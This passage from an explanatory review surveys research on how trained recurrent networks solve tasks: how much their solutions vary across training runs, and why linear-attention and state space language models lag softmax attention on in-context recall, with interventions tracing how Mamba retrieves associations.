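3. Merge two paths where they converge. The test is the distance between the two states divided by their average speed, so fast-moving states can be further apart and still count as converging.
4. Simplify the resulting graph with a set of rules that each remove redundant detail from up to four neighbouring nodes.

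Each remaining node stands for a region of the state space with one output and the same possible pasts and futures. The edges show where the state moves without input and where each input sends it. In the second interval network, the limit cycle appears as a node with an edge back to itself. The graph also shows that another Set pulse after Go would trigger a second response.

The number of types depends partly on these choices. A stricter threshold for merging paths keeps more detail and could split one type into several. The simplification also discards durations, so the graph for interval reproduction separates the main kinds of solution but doesn't show how a network measures time. Still, the 400 networks reduced to a handful of common graphs, which would be surprising if each had learned a different solution.

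Turner and colleagues also tested whether activity recorded during the training task could predict a network's type. A classifier did better than chance but often confused the two most common types in interval reproduction. Networks of these two types behave differently only after the Go pulse, so the recorded activity contains little that distinguishes them.

### Shared dynamics under different geometry

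An earlier and larger study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks spanned four architectures, including the plain RNN, the GRU and the LSTM, and differed in activation function, number of units, regularisation strength and random seed.

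One task was a flip-flop with three independent bits. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Saddle points between them directed the state to the correct corner after each input. For each network, the researchers drew a graph linking the fixed points by how often a state starting near one moved to another. These graphs were very similar across all four architectures.

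The researchers also compared the networks' geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks that received the same inputs. By this measure, however, the networks fell into groups according to their architecture and activation function. They could all have cubes with eight corners, but the shapes differed in ways that no linear transformation could remove.

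The other two tasks gave similar results. In one, the network had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. For each frequency, the state circled a single fixed point, and the rotation near that point roughly matched the frequency. In the other, context-dependent integration, the network had to sum one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All four architectures formed approximate line attractors. The plain RNN used a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread the same computation over many directions.

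The flip-flop results exclude less than 10% of the networks, because the method for comparing graphs requires every network to have the same number of fixed points. The excluded networks were among the most likely to have found another solution, but there were too few to change the overall result. The measure of geometry can also reflect a network's design more than what it has learned. On the integration task, an untrained network could appear more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions did to each other.

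#### How both results can hold

Turner and colleagues say their results are only superficially opposite to these, and suggest that the choice of tasks explains much of the difference. The flip-flop, sine wave and running-total tasks all require a correct output at every step, so the state must always hold the right information. In Turner's tasks, the informative output comes only once, near the end of a trial, and the state can follow many paths before then. To check this explanation, Turner and colleagues trained plain RNNs on context-dependent integration. All of these networks formed approximate line attractors. Their errors on unusual inputs varied in size, but the networks did not split into distinct types.

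The answer also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. A plain RNN and an LSTM that each store three bits in eight fixed points have the same mechanism if we define mechanism by the pattern of fixed points, but different mechanisms if we define it by geometry. Turner's two most common solutions to interval reproduction are much the same up to the Go pulse and clearly different after it. Treating them as one solution might be reasonable for a neuroscientist who wants to explain an animal's behaviour on one task, but not for an engineer who needs to know what a network will do with unexpected inputs.

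Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every network, a largely separate group of units produced the slowest rhythm, but the overlap among the units producing the other three varied between training runs. The networks switched rhythms by activating different units, shifting average activity or changing the timing between units, and the method used for a given pair of rhythms also varied.

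### Which training choices change the variety

Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much solutions vary and what controls the variation. They trained 3,400 plain RNNs, with 50 random starts for each condition, on flip-flops, delayed discrimination, sine waves and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction. Training stopped shortly after the error reached a fixed threshold for each task. They then measured variety at three levels:

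- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and took the standard deviation of the networks' losses.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity that predicts the next step from the previous ones, and measured how far two networks' rules differ after the best possible rotation.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two recurrent matrices after renumbering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible:

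$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \left\| W_1 - P^\top W_2 P \right\|$$

The permutation matrix $P$ does the renumbering, so two networks that differ only in the order of their units have a distance of zero.

| Change | Variety in behaviour | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | falls | rises |
| Stronger feature learning | rises | falls | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
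| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | falls | falls | falls |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The networks' dynamics became less varied, which supports Cao and Yamins's hypothesis that harder tasks have fewer solutions. This result also fits Turner's explanation, since requiring a correct output at every step is another way to constrain the state.

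The weights may have become more varied at the same time because harder tasks require more feature learning. A network can solve an easy task mostly with the random features it starts with, but a harder task forces it to learn new ones, which moves its weights further from their starting values. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling the strength of feature learning directly. Stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights more different. It also made behaviour on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks fitted the training trials too closely. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can therefore still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

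Huang and colleagues held feature learning constant as the networks grew, so their result does not mean that simply adding units makes networks more alike. Adding units to an ordinary RNN also weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied. The researchers also divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights, which may account for part of the fall in weight variety. For matrices of unrelated random numbers with a fixed spread, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of weights, so the divided distance falls as the matrices get larger.

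The measure of behaviour can also miss differences like those Turner and colleagues found. A network that produces Go too early and one that produces it twice could have the same loss on long trials, and the standard deviation would then not reflect the difference between them.

The networks' training losses were close but not equal. Within a condition, the standard deviation of the final loss ranged from about 1% to 18% of the mean. This variation probably doesn't explain the results, because it did not change consistently with any of the four factors.

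In a plain-language article with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers to use larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks if they want to find a shared mechanism. Those who want to model differences between individual animals can use smaller networks or weaker feature learning.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

When many networks agree, the task may allow only one solution, or training may favour one of several. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these explanations by deliberately training networks to differ from earlier ones. They first train a reference network in the usual way. A second network then learns the same task with an added penalty:

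$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, S(R_2, R_1)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, and $S$ measures how well a linear function of the new network's activity $R_2$ predicts the reference network's activity $R_1$. The penalty ignores the part of the activity that directly drives the output, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. If the penalty instead measured how well $R_1$ predicts $R_2$, the new network could copy the old solution and lower the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity. A third network can then be trained with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

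Forty networks trained in the ordinary way on context-dependent integration, from ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, all developed the familiar line attractors. The penalised networks also learned the task, but their states oscillated and did not keep the running total on a line of fixed points. On the three-bit flip-flop, they held the bits without stable fixed points. In some difficult or unfamiliar conditions, the penalised networks did better than the ordinary ones. The agreement that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found therefore depends on how researchers normally train RNNs as well as on the task.

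Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analyse this preference in a task simple enough to treat mathematically. A network without a squashing function receives a pulse of size $z$ and must output $z$ after a delay $\tau$. The loss ignores the output at all other times. With recurrent weights $W$, input weights $b$ and output weights $c$, the network is perfect whenever

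$$c^\top e^{(W - I)\tau}\, b = 1$$

Many combinations of weights give zero loss. For example, a single unit with an output weight of 1 and a delay of 5 can have no recurrent connection. The signal then decays to 1/148 of its original size, so the input weight must be 148. The unit can also be a line attractor, with an input weight of 1 and a recurrent weight of 1 that preserves the signal perfectly.

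In larger networks, keeping the weights small favours a single persistent direction of this kind, and under certain assumptions gradient descent from small starting weights also leads to this solution. But its activity continues through the whole delay and beyond. Keeping total activity low favours a chain, in which the signal passes through many directions in turn and grows until it reaches the output at about the right time. Chains need large weights and amplify noise along with the signal, so a network that must withstand noise can't reduce its activity as far.

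In the low-activity networks, a small push had the greatest effect on the output in directions other than those with the most activity. Researchers often begin by plotting the few directions in which activity varies most, so in these networks they could miss the activity that determines the answer.

### A mechanism traced to single neurons

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, traced one solution from the overall movement of the network's state down to individual units. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states and produces symbols with different probabilities in each. Neuroscientists use such models to divide an animal's natural behaviour into distinct modes. Torre and colleagues gave plain RNNs only random noise as input and trained them to produce sequences with the same statistics as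 several hidden Markov models.

Without noise, each trained RNN's state always settled at the same single fixed point, so the networks were not using noise to jump between stable fixed points, one for each hidden state of the model they were trained on. With noise, the state of a network trained on a two-state model moved around a closed orbit. It moved slowly through two regions, each with its own output probabilities, and crossed quickly between them.

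To find out what triggered a crossing, the researchers restarted the network many times from the same state with different noise. When it started in a slow region, its paths spread out and only some left the region. Once a crossing had begun, different noise hardly changed its course. Crossings must therefore be triggered in a zone at the edge of each slow region.

The behaviour of six units, in two groups of three, fits this. Their activation function outputs zero for any negative input. In the slow regions, their input was strongly negative, so they were silent. At the edge, it was close to zero, so a little noise could switch them on, and it became positive during a crossing in one direction or the other. The recurrent weights suggest that the units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group, while about 70 other units, in two populations, accumulate noise and pass it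 to the six.

Silencing these six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, trapped the state in its current slow region. Removing the noise input to the populations that drive them had the same effect. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the opposite region. The same manipulations on control units left the switching intact. The usual objection to zeroing a unit, that zero may be an abnormal value for it, is weaker here because these units are usually silent.

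Networks trained on hidden Markov models with more states had similar slow regions and crossings, and in some, several such orbits were joined. This suggests that the mechanism is not unique to one network. Training many networks on the same two-state model, and sorting them as Turner and colleagues did, would show how often other solutions appear.

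## Where modern recurrent language models lose to attention, token by token

Large language models with different designs can also reach nearly the same loss but be good at different things. Recurrent models have become attractive again because their state stays the same size however long the text is, while the memory used by softmax attention grows. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that this fixed size also limits how much of the text the model can retain.

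LSTMs have this advantage too, but linear attention and state space models also train faster. Some developers combine such layers with ordinary attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* examines two released models of this kind, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B.

Purely recurrent models can now match transformers of similar size in perplexity, partly because any reasonable design predicts most tokens easily, according to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026). Few tokens require exact recall of something far back in the text, so a weakness on those tokens barely affects the average, as with agreement errors.

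### The recall gap in gated convolutions

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure this weakness in ordinary text. The researchers trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The transformers' perplexities were up to 2.1 points lower than those of the alternatives, and the researchers suspected that associative recall explained the gap. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Tim Rice", a model capable of associative recall should easily predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again.

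Nobody has labelled which tokens in the Pile require recall, so a new rule, later adopted by Lindqvist and Orvieto, was used to identify them. It counts the second token of a rare two-token sequence when that sequence has already occurred in the same context, which made 6.4% of the tokens recall tokens. Like the memory oracle of 2015, the rule picks out text that the model has already had a chance to read.

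They then calculated how much of a model's overall deficit came from these tokens. If $p$ is the proportion of recall tokens, $L_R$ the average loss on them and $L$ the average loss on all tokens, the share is

$$\min\left(\frac{p\,\left(L_R^{\text{model}} - L_R^{\text{attention}}\right)}{L^{\text{model}} - L^{\text{attention}}},\; 1\right)$$

On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the loss gap. For the RWKV model with about 350 million parameters, the loss on recall tokens was 0.66 nats higher than the transformer's, which adds 0.042 nats to the average loss over all tokens. But the overall gap was only 0.036 nats, because RWKV did slightly better than the transformer on the other tokens. The recall tokens' share for RWKV would therefore be above 100%, so it is capped at 100%.

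The 82% figure is less precise than it looks. For Hyena, another model of this size, the paper lists a share of 98.2%, but the published losses give roughly two thirds. It is safer to conclude only that recall tokens account for most of the gap.

The result also applies mainly to gated convolutions, which made up almost all the alternatives to attention that were tested. These models combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance and stay the same for every text. A filter that retrieves a token from ten places back does not help when the matching token is 700 places back. RWKV is usually called a recurrent network, but Arora and colleagues show that the version they tested can be written as a gated convolution. Linear attention compares the current token with stored keys, so it does not necessarily have the same weakness.

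An experiment supports their explanation. They added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution, but applied it only to tokens that had already appeared in the context. In models with about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens instead did not narrow the gap.

### Four linear-attention models

Lindqvist and Orvieto used this rule to compare softmax attention with four kinds of linear attention. Gated Linear Attention has a forget gate, DeltaNet uses the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention combine the two. They put each kind into the same surrounding network, with about 340 million parameters, and trained it on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages.

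They then measured the loss on 16 million new tokens, of which 1.7% were recall tokens. The table gives the softmax model's loss in nats and each linear model's loss minus that figure, so a positive difference means the linear model did worse. The last four rows cover the second appearance of rare tokens, split by whether the preceding token was the same as the first time.

| Kind of token | Number | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated Linear Attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
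|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 15,712,918 | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| All recall tokens | 273,070 | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Recall, 1–511 tokens back | 226,922 | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Recall, 512 or more back | 46,148 | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Different token before, 1–511 back | 16,158 | 4.03 | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.04 | −0.11 |
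| Different token before, 512 or more back | 3,541 | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Same token before, 1–511 back | 12,472 | 1.79 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Same token before, 512 or more back | 3,158 | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

The first two rows are enough to calculate the overall difference between Kimi Delta Attention and softmax attention:

$$\frac{15{,}712{,}918 \times (-0.02) + 273{,}070 \times 0.12}{15{,}985{,}988} \approx -0.018$$

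Kimi Delta Attention therefore has the lower average loss by about 0.018 nats (0.013 to 0.023, allowing for rounding in the table), although it is clearly worse at recall. Its loss on recall tokens would have to be about 1.15 nats higher than the softmax model's for the two averages to be equal.

The other three linear models have slightly worse average losses than softmax attention. Applying the formula from *Zoology* to the rounded losses attributes only about 7% of DeltaNet's gap to recall tokens, 16% of Gated Linear Attention's and 20% of Gated DeltaNet's. These shares are much smaller than for gated convolutions, where recall explained most of the gap. Kimi Delta Attention has no overall gap, so the convention in *Zoology* of counting such cases as 100% would be misleading.

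Softmax attention has its largest advantage when a rare token reappears after at least 512 tokens and follows the same token as before (lower rows). The linear models' losses are then 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher. A gap of 0.52 nats means that the softmax model typically gave the correct token about 1.7 times as much probability. When the preceding token is different, the gap at the same distance is at most 0.20 nats. The linear models are therefore weakest at using an exact cue to find something far back in the text.

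### Changing the prompt

To find out whether this weakness affects the models' answers, Lindqvist and Orvieto used six standard tests in which the prompt includes a document containing the answer. On the four question-answering tests, softmax attention was on average only slightly better than the linear models. But in these tests, the rest of the prompt rarely repeats the document's wording. For example, a TriviaQA prompt might ask the model to complete a sentence about which singer played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*, while the document says "Goblin King (played by David Bowie)".

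The researchers replaced the original prompt with the four words just before the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by". A model might also know the answer from its training, so they replaced "David Bowie" throughout the document with random words, "Syrup Check", and counted how often the model produced those words. The table shows the results for 1,190 TriviaQA questions.

| Prompt | Softmax | Kimi Delta Attention |
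|---|---|---|
| Original question | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Four words before the answer | 73.8% | 60.3% |

The two-point difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the 13.5-point difference in the second is unlikely to be. The exact cue helps both models a great deal, especially the softmax model. With the original question, both models still gave the true answer 13% to 15% of the time, about as often as they did without a document, so they had probably learned it in training. The low scores in the first row may also reflect odd substitutes, such as "Syrup Check" for a singer's name.

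On Natural Questions, the gap appears even with the original prompts. With unaltered documents, the softmax model led by 23.4% to 15.3%, and the exact cue increased its lead to 30 points. Natural Questions prompts average about 1,800 tokens, compared with about 350 for TriviaQA, so the difference between the tests fits the pattern in the losses, where the gap grows with distance.

### How much a fixed-size state can hold

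The linear models may do worse because their states are too small. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how much a state can hold by training small models on lists of random key–value pairs. After reading a list, the model sees some of the keys again and must return the value for each. *Zoology* introduced this version of the task because gated convolutions were already almost perfect on an older version with only one key to look up.

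The number of pairs a layer could retrieve grew in proportion to $S$, the number of entries in its state. A layer could retrieve about $S/32$ pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and about $S/36$ with 32,768. Changing the number of parameters or the arrangement of the state made much less difference. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that gated linear attention needs a larger state as the number of pairs grows, while softmax attention solves every case.

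Koren and colleagues explain this relationship mathematically for a simplified Mamba layer. A state matrix can hold more pairs than it has orthogonal keys, because the correct value only has to score higher than the others and need not come back exactly. Every other stored pair adds a little noise. These contributions point in different directions and partly cancel, so with $n$ pairs the noise grows like $\sqrt{n}$, and a larger state reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The correct value must also beat the highest of about $V$ noisy scores, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and that highest score grows like $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$. Retrieval therefore works, up to a constant factor, as long as

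$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{n}} > \sqrt{2 \ln V}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < \frac{S}{2 \ln V}$$

The capacity measurements fit this well. Raising $V$ from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens increases $\ln V$ by 15%, and the number of state entries needed per pair rose by 12.5%.

One layer of the 340-million-parameter models has 131,072 state entries, which should be enough for about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this with 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. A single DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. The language models have 20 layers, and a 4,096-token stretch of their web text contains only about 70 recall tokens.

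This comparison overstates the language models' capacity, because they must also store other information and cannot predict which 70 tokens will matter. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) emphasises this problem of selecting what to store. A recurrent model has to store only the relevant fact if the question comes before the document, but if the question comes afterwards, the model must already have stored everything that someone might ask about.

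Because a recurrent model has to select what to keep in its fixed-size state, "Just read twice" gave models the document and the question twice, so that they had seen the question before the second reading. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 16 models and six tests. Transformers also gained, although they keep every token and don't have to select. With 1.3 billion parameters and the same training data, Mamba improved from 34.7% to 46.5% and a transformer from 47.8% to 57.8%. Repetition narrowed the gap between them by less than two points, so most of the benefit probably has little to do with Mamba's fixed-size state.

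The four linear models' capacity on artificial tasks also does not predict how well they recall ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. DeltaNet got 90.4% right, but Kimi Delta Attention got only 48.5%, because after training, 44% of its key channels lost half their content in less than one step. Yet Kimi Delta Attention had the smallest recall gap on web text.

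### Giving the models more reason to recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto argue that linear-attention models have enough capacity but that ordinary training does too little to make them use it. They tested this by giving trained language models a passage of 2,048 tokens and then having them predict the same passage token by token. The softmax model predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly. DeltaNet predicted 56%, only slightly above the roughly half that a model can predict without having seen the passage.

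After further training on copying alone, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% accuracy on passages twice as long, so its state was already large enough to hold them. However, its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%, so the experiment does not show that the model can hold a long passage and remain good at everything else.

The researchers then tried two milder changes during the last 20% of ordinary training. The first copied short stretches of text, averaging 64 tokens, to later places in the same context. The second gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the full context than with at most the last 512 tokens:

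$$w = \begin{cases} \min(p_{\text{full}}/p_{\text{short}},\; 5) & \text{if } \ln(p_{\text{full}}/p_{\text{short}}) > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if the model gives a token a probability of 0.4 with the full context and 0.1 with the short one, that token counts four times. A token whose distant cue the model hasn't yet learned to use gets no extra weight, so this method mainly strengthens recall that has begun to develop.

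The next table shows the loss on recall tokens whose earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. The first two rows compare each model with the softmax model after standard training. The third compares it with a softmax model that also received both changes.

| Training | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated Linear Attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
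| Both changes | −0.37 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Both changes, compared with softmax trained the same way | 0 | +0.32 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.22 |

All four linear models overtook the standard softmax model, which is strong evidence that they had unused capacity. But the same training also improved the softmax model, and the gap between equally trained models shrank by only 30% to 40%. At distances below 512 tokens, the gap hardly changed. Weak incentives seem to explain part of the deficit. The rest could come from how linear attention retrieves information, which may make recall harder to learn, or from limited capacity once the state has to serve many purposes.

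*Log-Linear Attention* (2025) provides some evidence that limited state capacity contributes to the gap. It replaces the single state of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet with a set of states that grows slowly with the length of the text, and this lowered the loss at positions throughout the context. The change also affects how the models organise and retrieve information, so the added capacity may not be the only cause of the improvement.

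The changes improved recall but raised average loss, so a researcher who looked only at average loss would have rejected them. For Kimi Delta Attention, both changes together raised the loss on new text by 0.054 nats, three times its original advantage over softmax attention. But its accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose from 21.0% to 39.1%, and to 48.9% when the changes applied throughout training.

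Better recall of single tokens did not always produce better answers. In one test, the models had to find a number hidden in a 4,000-token text. With one prompt format, the changes reduced Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 72% to 4%, although its accuracy on individual tokens, when given the correct earlier tokens, fell only from 95% to 88%.

### Who chooses the slice

The researchers defined recall tokens themselves, and another definition might give a different result. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the total in *Zoology* but 1.7% in the later study. Lindqvist and Orvieto investigated the difference by applying the same rule to two text collections with two tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

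| Text | Llama-2 tokeniser | GPT-2 tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| The Pile, public version | 3.8% | 4.3% |

The text and the tokeniser both affect the proportion, and the text affects it more. The researchers suggest that the remaining difference from 6.4% may come from the composition of the Pile, since the version they used lacks about a quarter of the original data. A figure such as 82% therefore also depends on the text and tokeniser, because the formula multiplies the recall gap by that proportion.

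The rule also misclassifies some tokens. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it counts only exact repetitions. In their example, a text describes an iPhone as over budget, and a model later predicts that an Android phone was "cheaper". This prediction requires the earlier information, but no pair of tokens is repeated. Conversely, a model may predict the end of a repeated pair from grammar or general knowledge, without using the earlier occurrence.

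One of the training experiments shows that recall tokens are an imperfect proxy for the ability to extract facts. Giving these tokens five times the normal weight substantially lowered Kimi Delta Attention's loss on them but raised its accuracy at extracting facts by only 2.6 points. Weighting tokens by how much they benefited from a longer context raised that accuracy by 8.5 points.

Different subsets of tokens give a similar result, which is more reassuring. Li and Merrill compared a transformer with a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model, each with about a billion parameters. Late in training, their average losses were roughly equal, but the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. The recurrent model did better on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated sequence.

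The second slice is less independent than the first. Li and Merrill chose its word classes because a larger model combining recurrence with attention had shown its greatest advantage on them, so a result favouring recurrence was to be expected. They had checked that the larger model's advantage was still greater on content words than on function words such as "the" after controlling for word frequency, difficulty, position and repetition.

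*MesaNet* (2025) compares each model's loss with a transformer's at different positions in the text, a way of grouping tokens that leaves less to the researcher's judgement. This can show whether a recurrent model falls behind as the context grows, but not whether the cause is poor recall or some other difficulty with long texts.

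## How recurrent models recall from context: interventions inside the network

The loss on recall tokens shows how often a recurrent model fails to retrieve something from its context, but not how it retrieves anything when it succeeds. To find out, Arora and colleagues carried out interchange interventions on small networks trained for associative recall. (The first author here is Aryaman Arora, while Simran Arora led *Zoology*.)

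### Restoring one activation at a time

Their task is the one from the earlier example, in which a model reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and should answer 3. The actual lists each had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, followed by a single query. The researchers trained two-layer networks of seven designs on about 100,000 lists. One design, Based, has a short convolution in its first layer and linear attention in its second. The convolution mixes each token with its immediate neighbours using fixed weights.

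As described earlier, they changed the key (the first C in the example) and then restored one activation from the intact list. They restored the second layer's input at only one token each time, either the key, the value (the 3) or the query (the last C).

The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for networks of width 256.

| Model | Intact list | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
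|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

In the attention network and Based, restoring the value fully recovers the answer. The first layer must therefore have added information about C to the activation at 3. The second layer can then use the last C to find the token with this information. Researchers call this two-step method induction.

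In Mamba and DeltaNet, restoring the value has no effect, while restoring the query recovers the answer. The first layer has already moved the answer to the last C before the second layer starts, which Arora and colleagues called direct retrieval. If restoring the key had recovered the answer, it would have meant that the second layer did all of the recall, and this did happen in a Mamba network of width 32.

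Hyena has the same pattern as Mamba but gives the right answer a probability of only 29.9%. The intervention shows where the answer comes from but doesn't measure how reliably the network finds it, and Arora and colleagues accept that accuracy is still needed to put such results in context. The scores also depend on how well training went. DeltaNet's score fell from 85.3% at width 64 to 55.5% at width 128 before recovering at width 256, so the small gap by which it trails Mamba means little.

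### What the first reading of Mamba missed

Direct retrieval is hard to reconcile with how a state space layer stores information. In the linear-attention update $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$, the key vector $k_t$ and value vector $v_t$ both come from the token at step $t$. When the first layer reads the 3 that follows C, it can store 3 under a key vector computed from 3, but it has no direct way to store 3 under one computed from C. Mamba's update has the same limitation.

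Mamba also has a short convolution in every layer, which acts before the state update. For each channel, it mixes the current token with the three before it:

$$\tilde{x}_t = w_0 \odot x_t + w_1 \odot x_{t-1} + w_2 \odot x_{t-2} + w_3 \odot x_{t-3}$$

Arora and colleagues shortened this convolution to three, two and one tokens, then removed it, training new networks each time. Mamba learned the task with two or more tokens. It scored close to zero with one token, which leaves only $w_0 \odot x_t$, or with no convolution. Based also failed when the researchers replaced its short convolution with a long one.

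This component ablation shows that Mamba needs the convolution to learn the task, but it does not show what the convolution does. The researchers therefore intervened inside the layers. They changed the key as before and restored the convolution's output at one token, before it reached the state update. They did this for all the Mamba networks they had trained with different widths and learning rates.

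Ten of these networks had learned the task to a useful degree. In nine of them, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the *next* key (F in the example) brought the answer back. The convolution at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the state update there can store both halves of the pair together. Only one network moved the key to the value, in its second layer.

So Mamba also associates the key with its value first and retrieves the value afterwards, which Arora and colleagues now count as a form of induction. Their first interventions missed this because they replaced activations only between layers. In Based, the convolution is a separate layer, so its output is visible at the boundary between layers. Mamba performs the convolution and the state update within one layer, so both steps finish before the boundary. The first interventions identified the correct layer but were misleading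 about how it performs recall.

Where the pairing happens may also depend on the length of the convolution. A convolution that covers only two tokens can't reach from F back to C, so networks with one probably pair the two at the 3. DeltaNet and Hyena were not tested with the same internal interventions, so their "direct retrieval" may also involve two steps.

The results for single-layer networks fit the revised account. One-layer Mamba answered 96.25% of queries correctly, compared with 91.25% for two-layer Mamba, while the one-layer attention and Based networks failed. A Mamba layer contains both steps, whereas attention and Based need a separate layer for each.

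### When keys and values are not neighbours

A short convolution is well suited to lists in which every value directly follows its key, but ordinary language is less regular. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John. If the text said that John had decided to have some chicken, the distance between "John" and "chicken" would change but their relation would not.

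They therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates strings of symbols with a hidden tree structure, and the network must output the parent of a given symbol. The distance between parent and child varies, so a rule such as "take the next token" does not work.

Mamba matched or beat every other model at every width. At width 256, it reached 93.4% without convolutions, ahead of Based at 92.2%, although convolutions still helped it. In these networks, restoring the value now brought back most of the answer. Mamba had learned to link the two symbols in one layer and retrieve the answer in the next, much as the attention network does.

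Removing the convolution therefore prevented networks from learning the list task, but on trees it led them to learn a different mechanism. Measuring only accuracy after the ablation would have suggested that the convolution hardly matters for trees, even though networks solve the task differently without it.

The networks may have achieved their high scores on trees partly by memorising likely answers rather than learning the general relation, because the task has only 20 symbols and some pairings are more common than others. When the researchers kept 20% of the possible query–answer pairs out of training, accuracy fell sharply for every design. The attention network of width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba seemed to rely on memorised pairs more than the other designs did, though it also generalised to some extent.

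### Gathering and aggregating in pretrained models

Networks of one to three layers trained on artificial lists may not work like language models. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for retrieval mechanisms in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model may have learned the right answer to a question but still fail the question, because it must also find that answer among the options and return its letter.

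Researchers broke the models down into heads, the parts of a layer that each move information between tokens in their own way. A recurrent layer also has heads. Its output is a weighted combination of earlier tokens, as in the sum $o_t = \sum_i (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$, so researchers can inspect and restrict the weights as they would in attention.

In both kinds of model, the researchers found attention heads that do two jobs. A gather head condenses each answer option into the activation at the option's last token, usually a line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries and gives the correct one the most weight. To test this, the researchers kept only the suspected heads in the last two layers of cut-down models and restricted those heads to these connections. They report that accuracy on MMLU stayed the same.

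They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, without its last 14 layers and with only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. It scored 66.3% on MMLU. Removing the gather head lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing the aggregate head instead lowered it to 25.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on tests of factual knowledge stayed at 39%.

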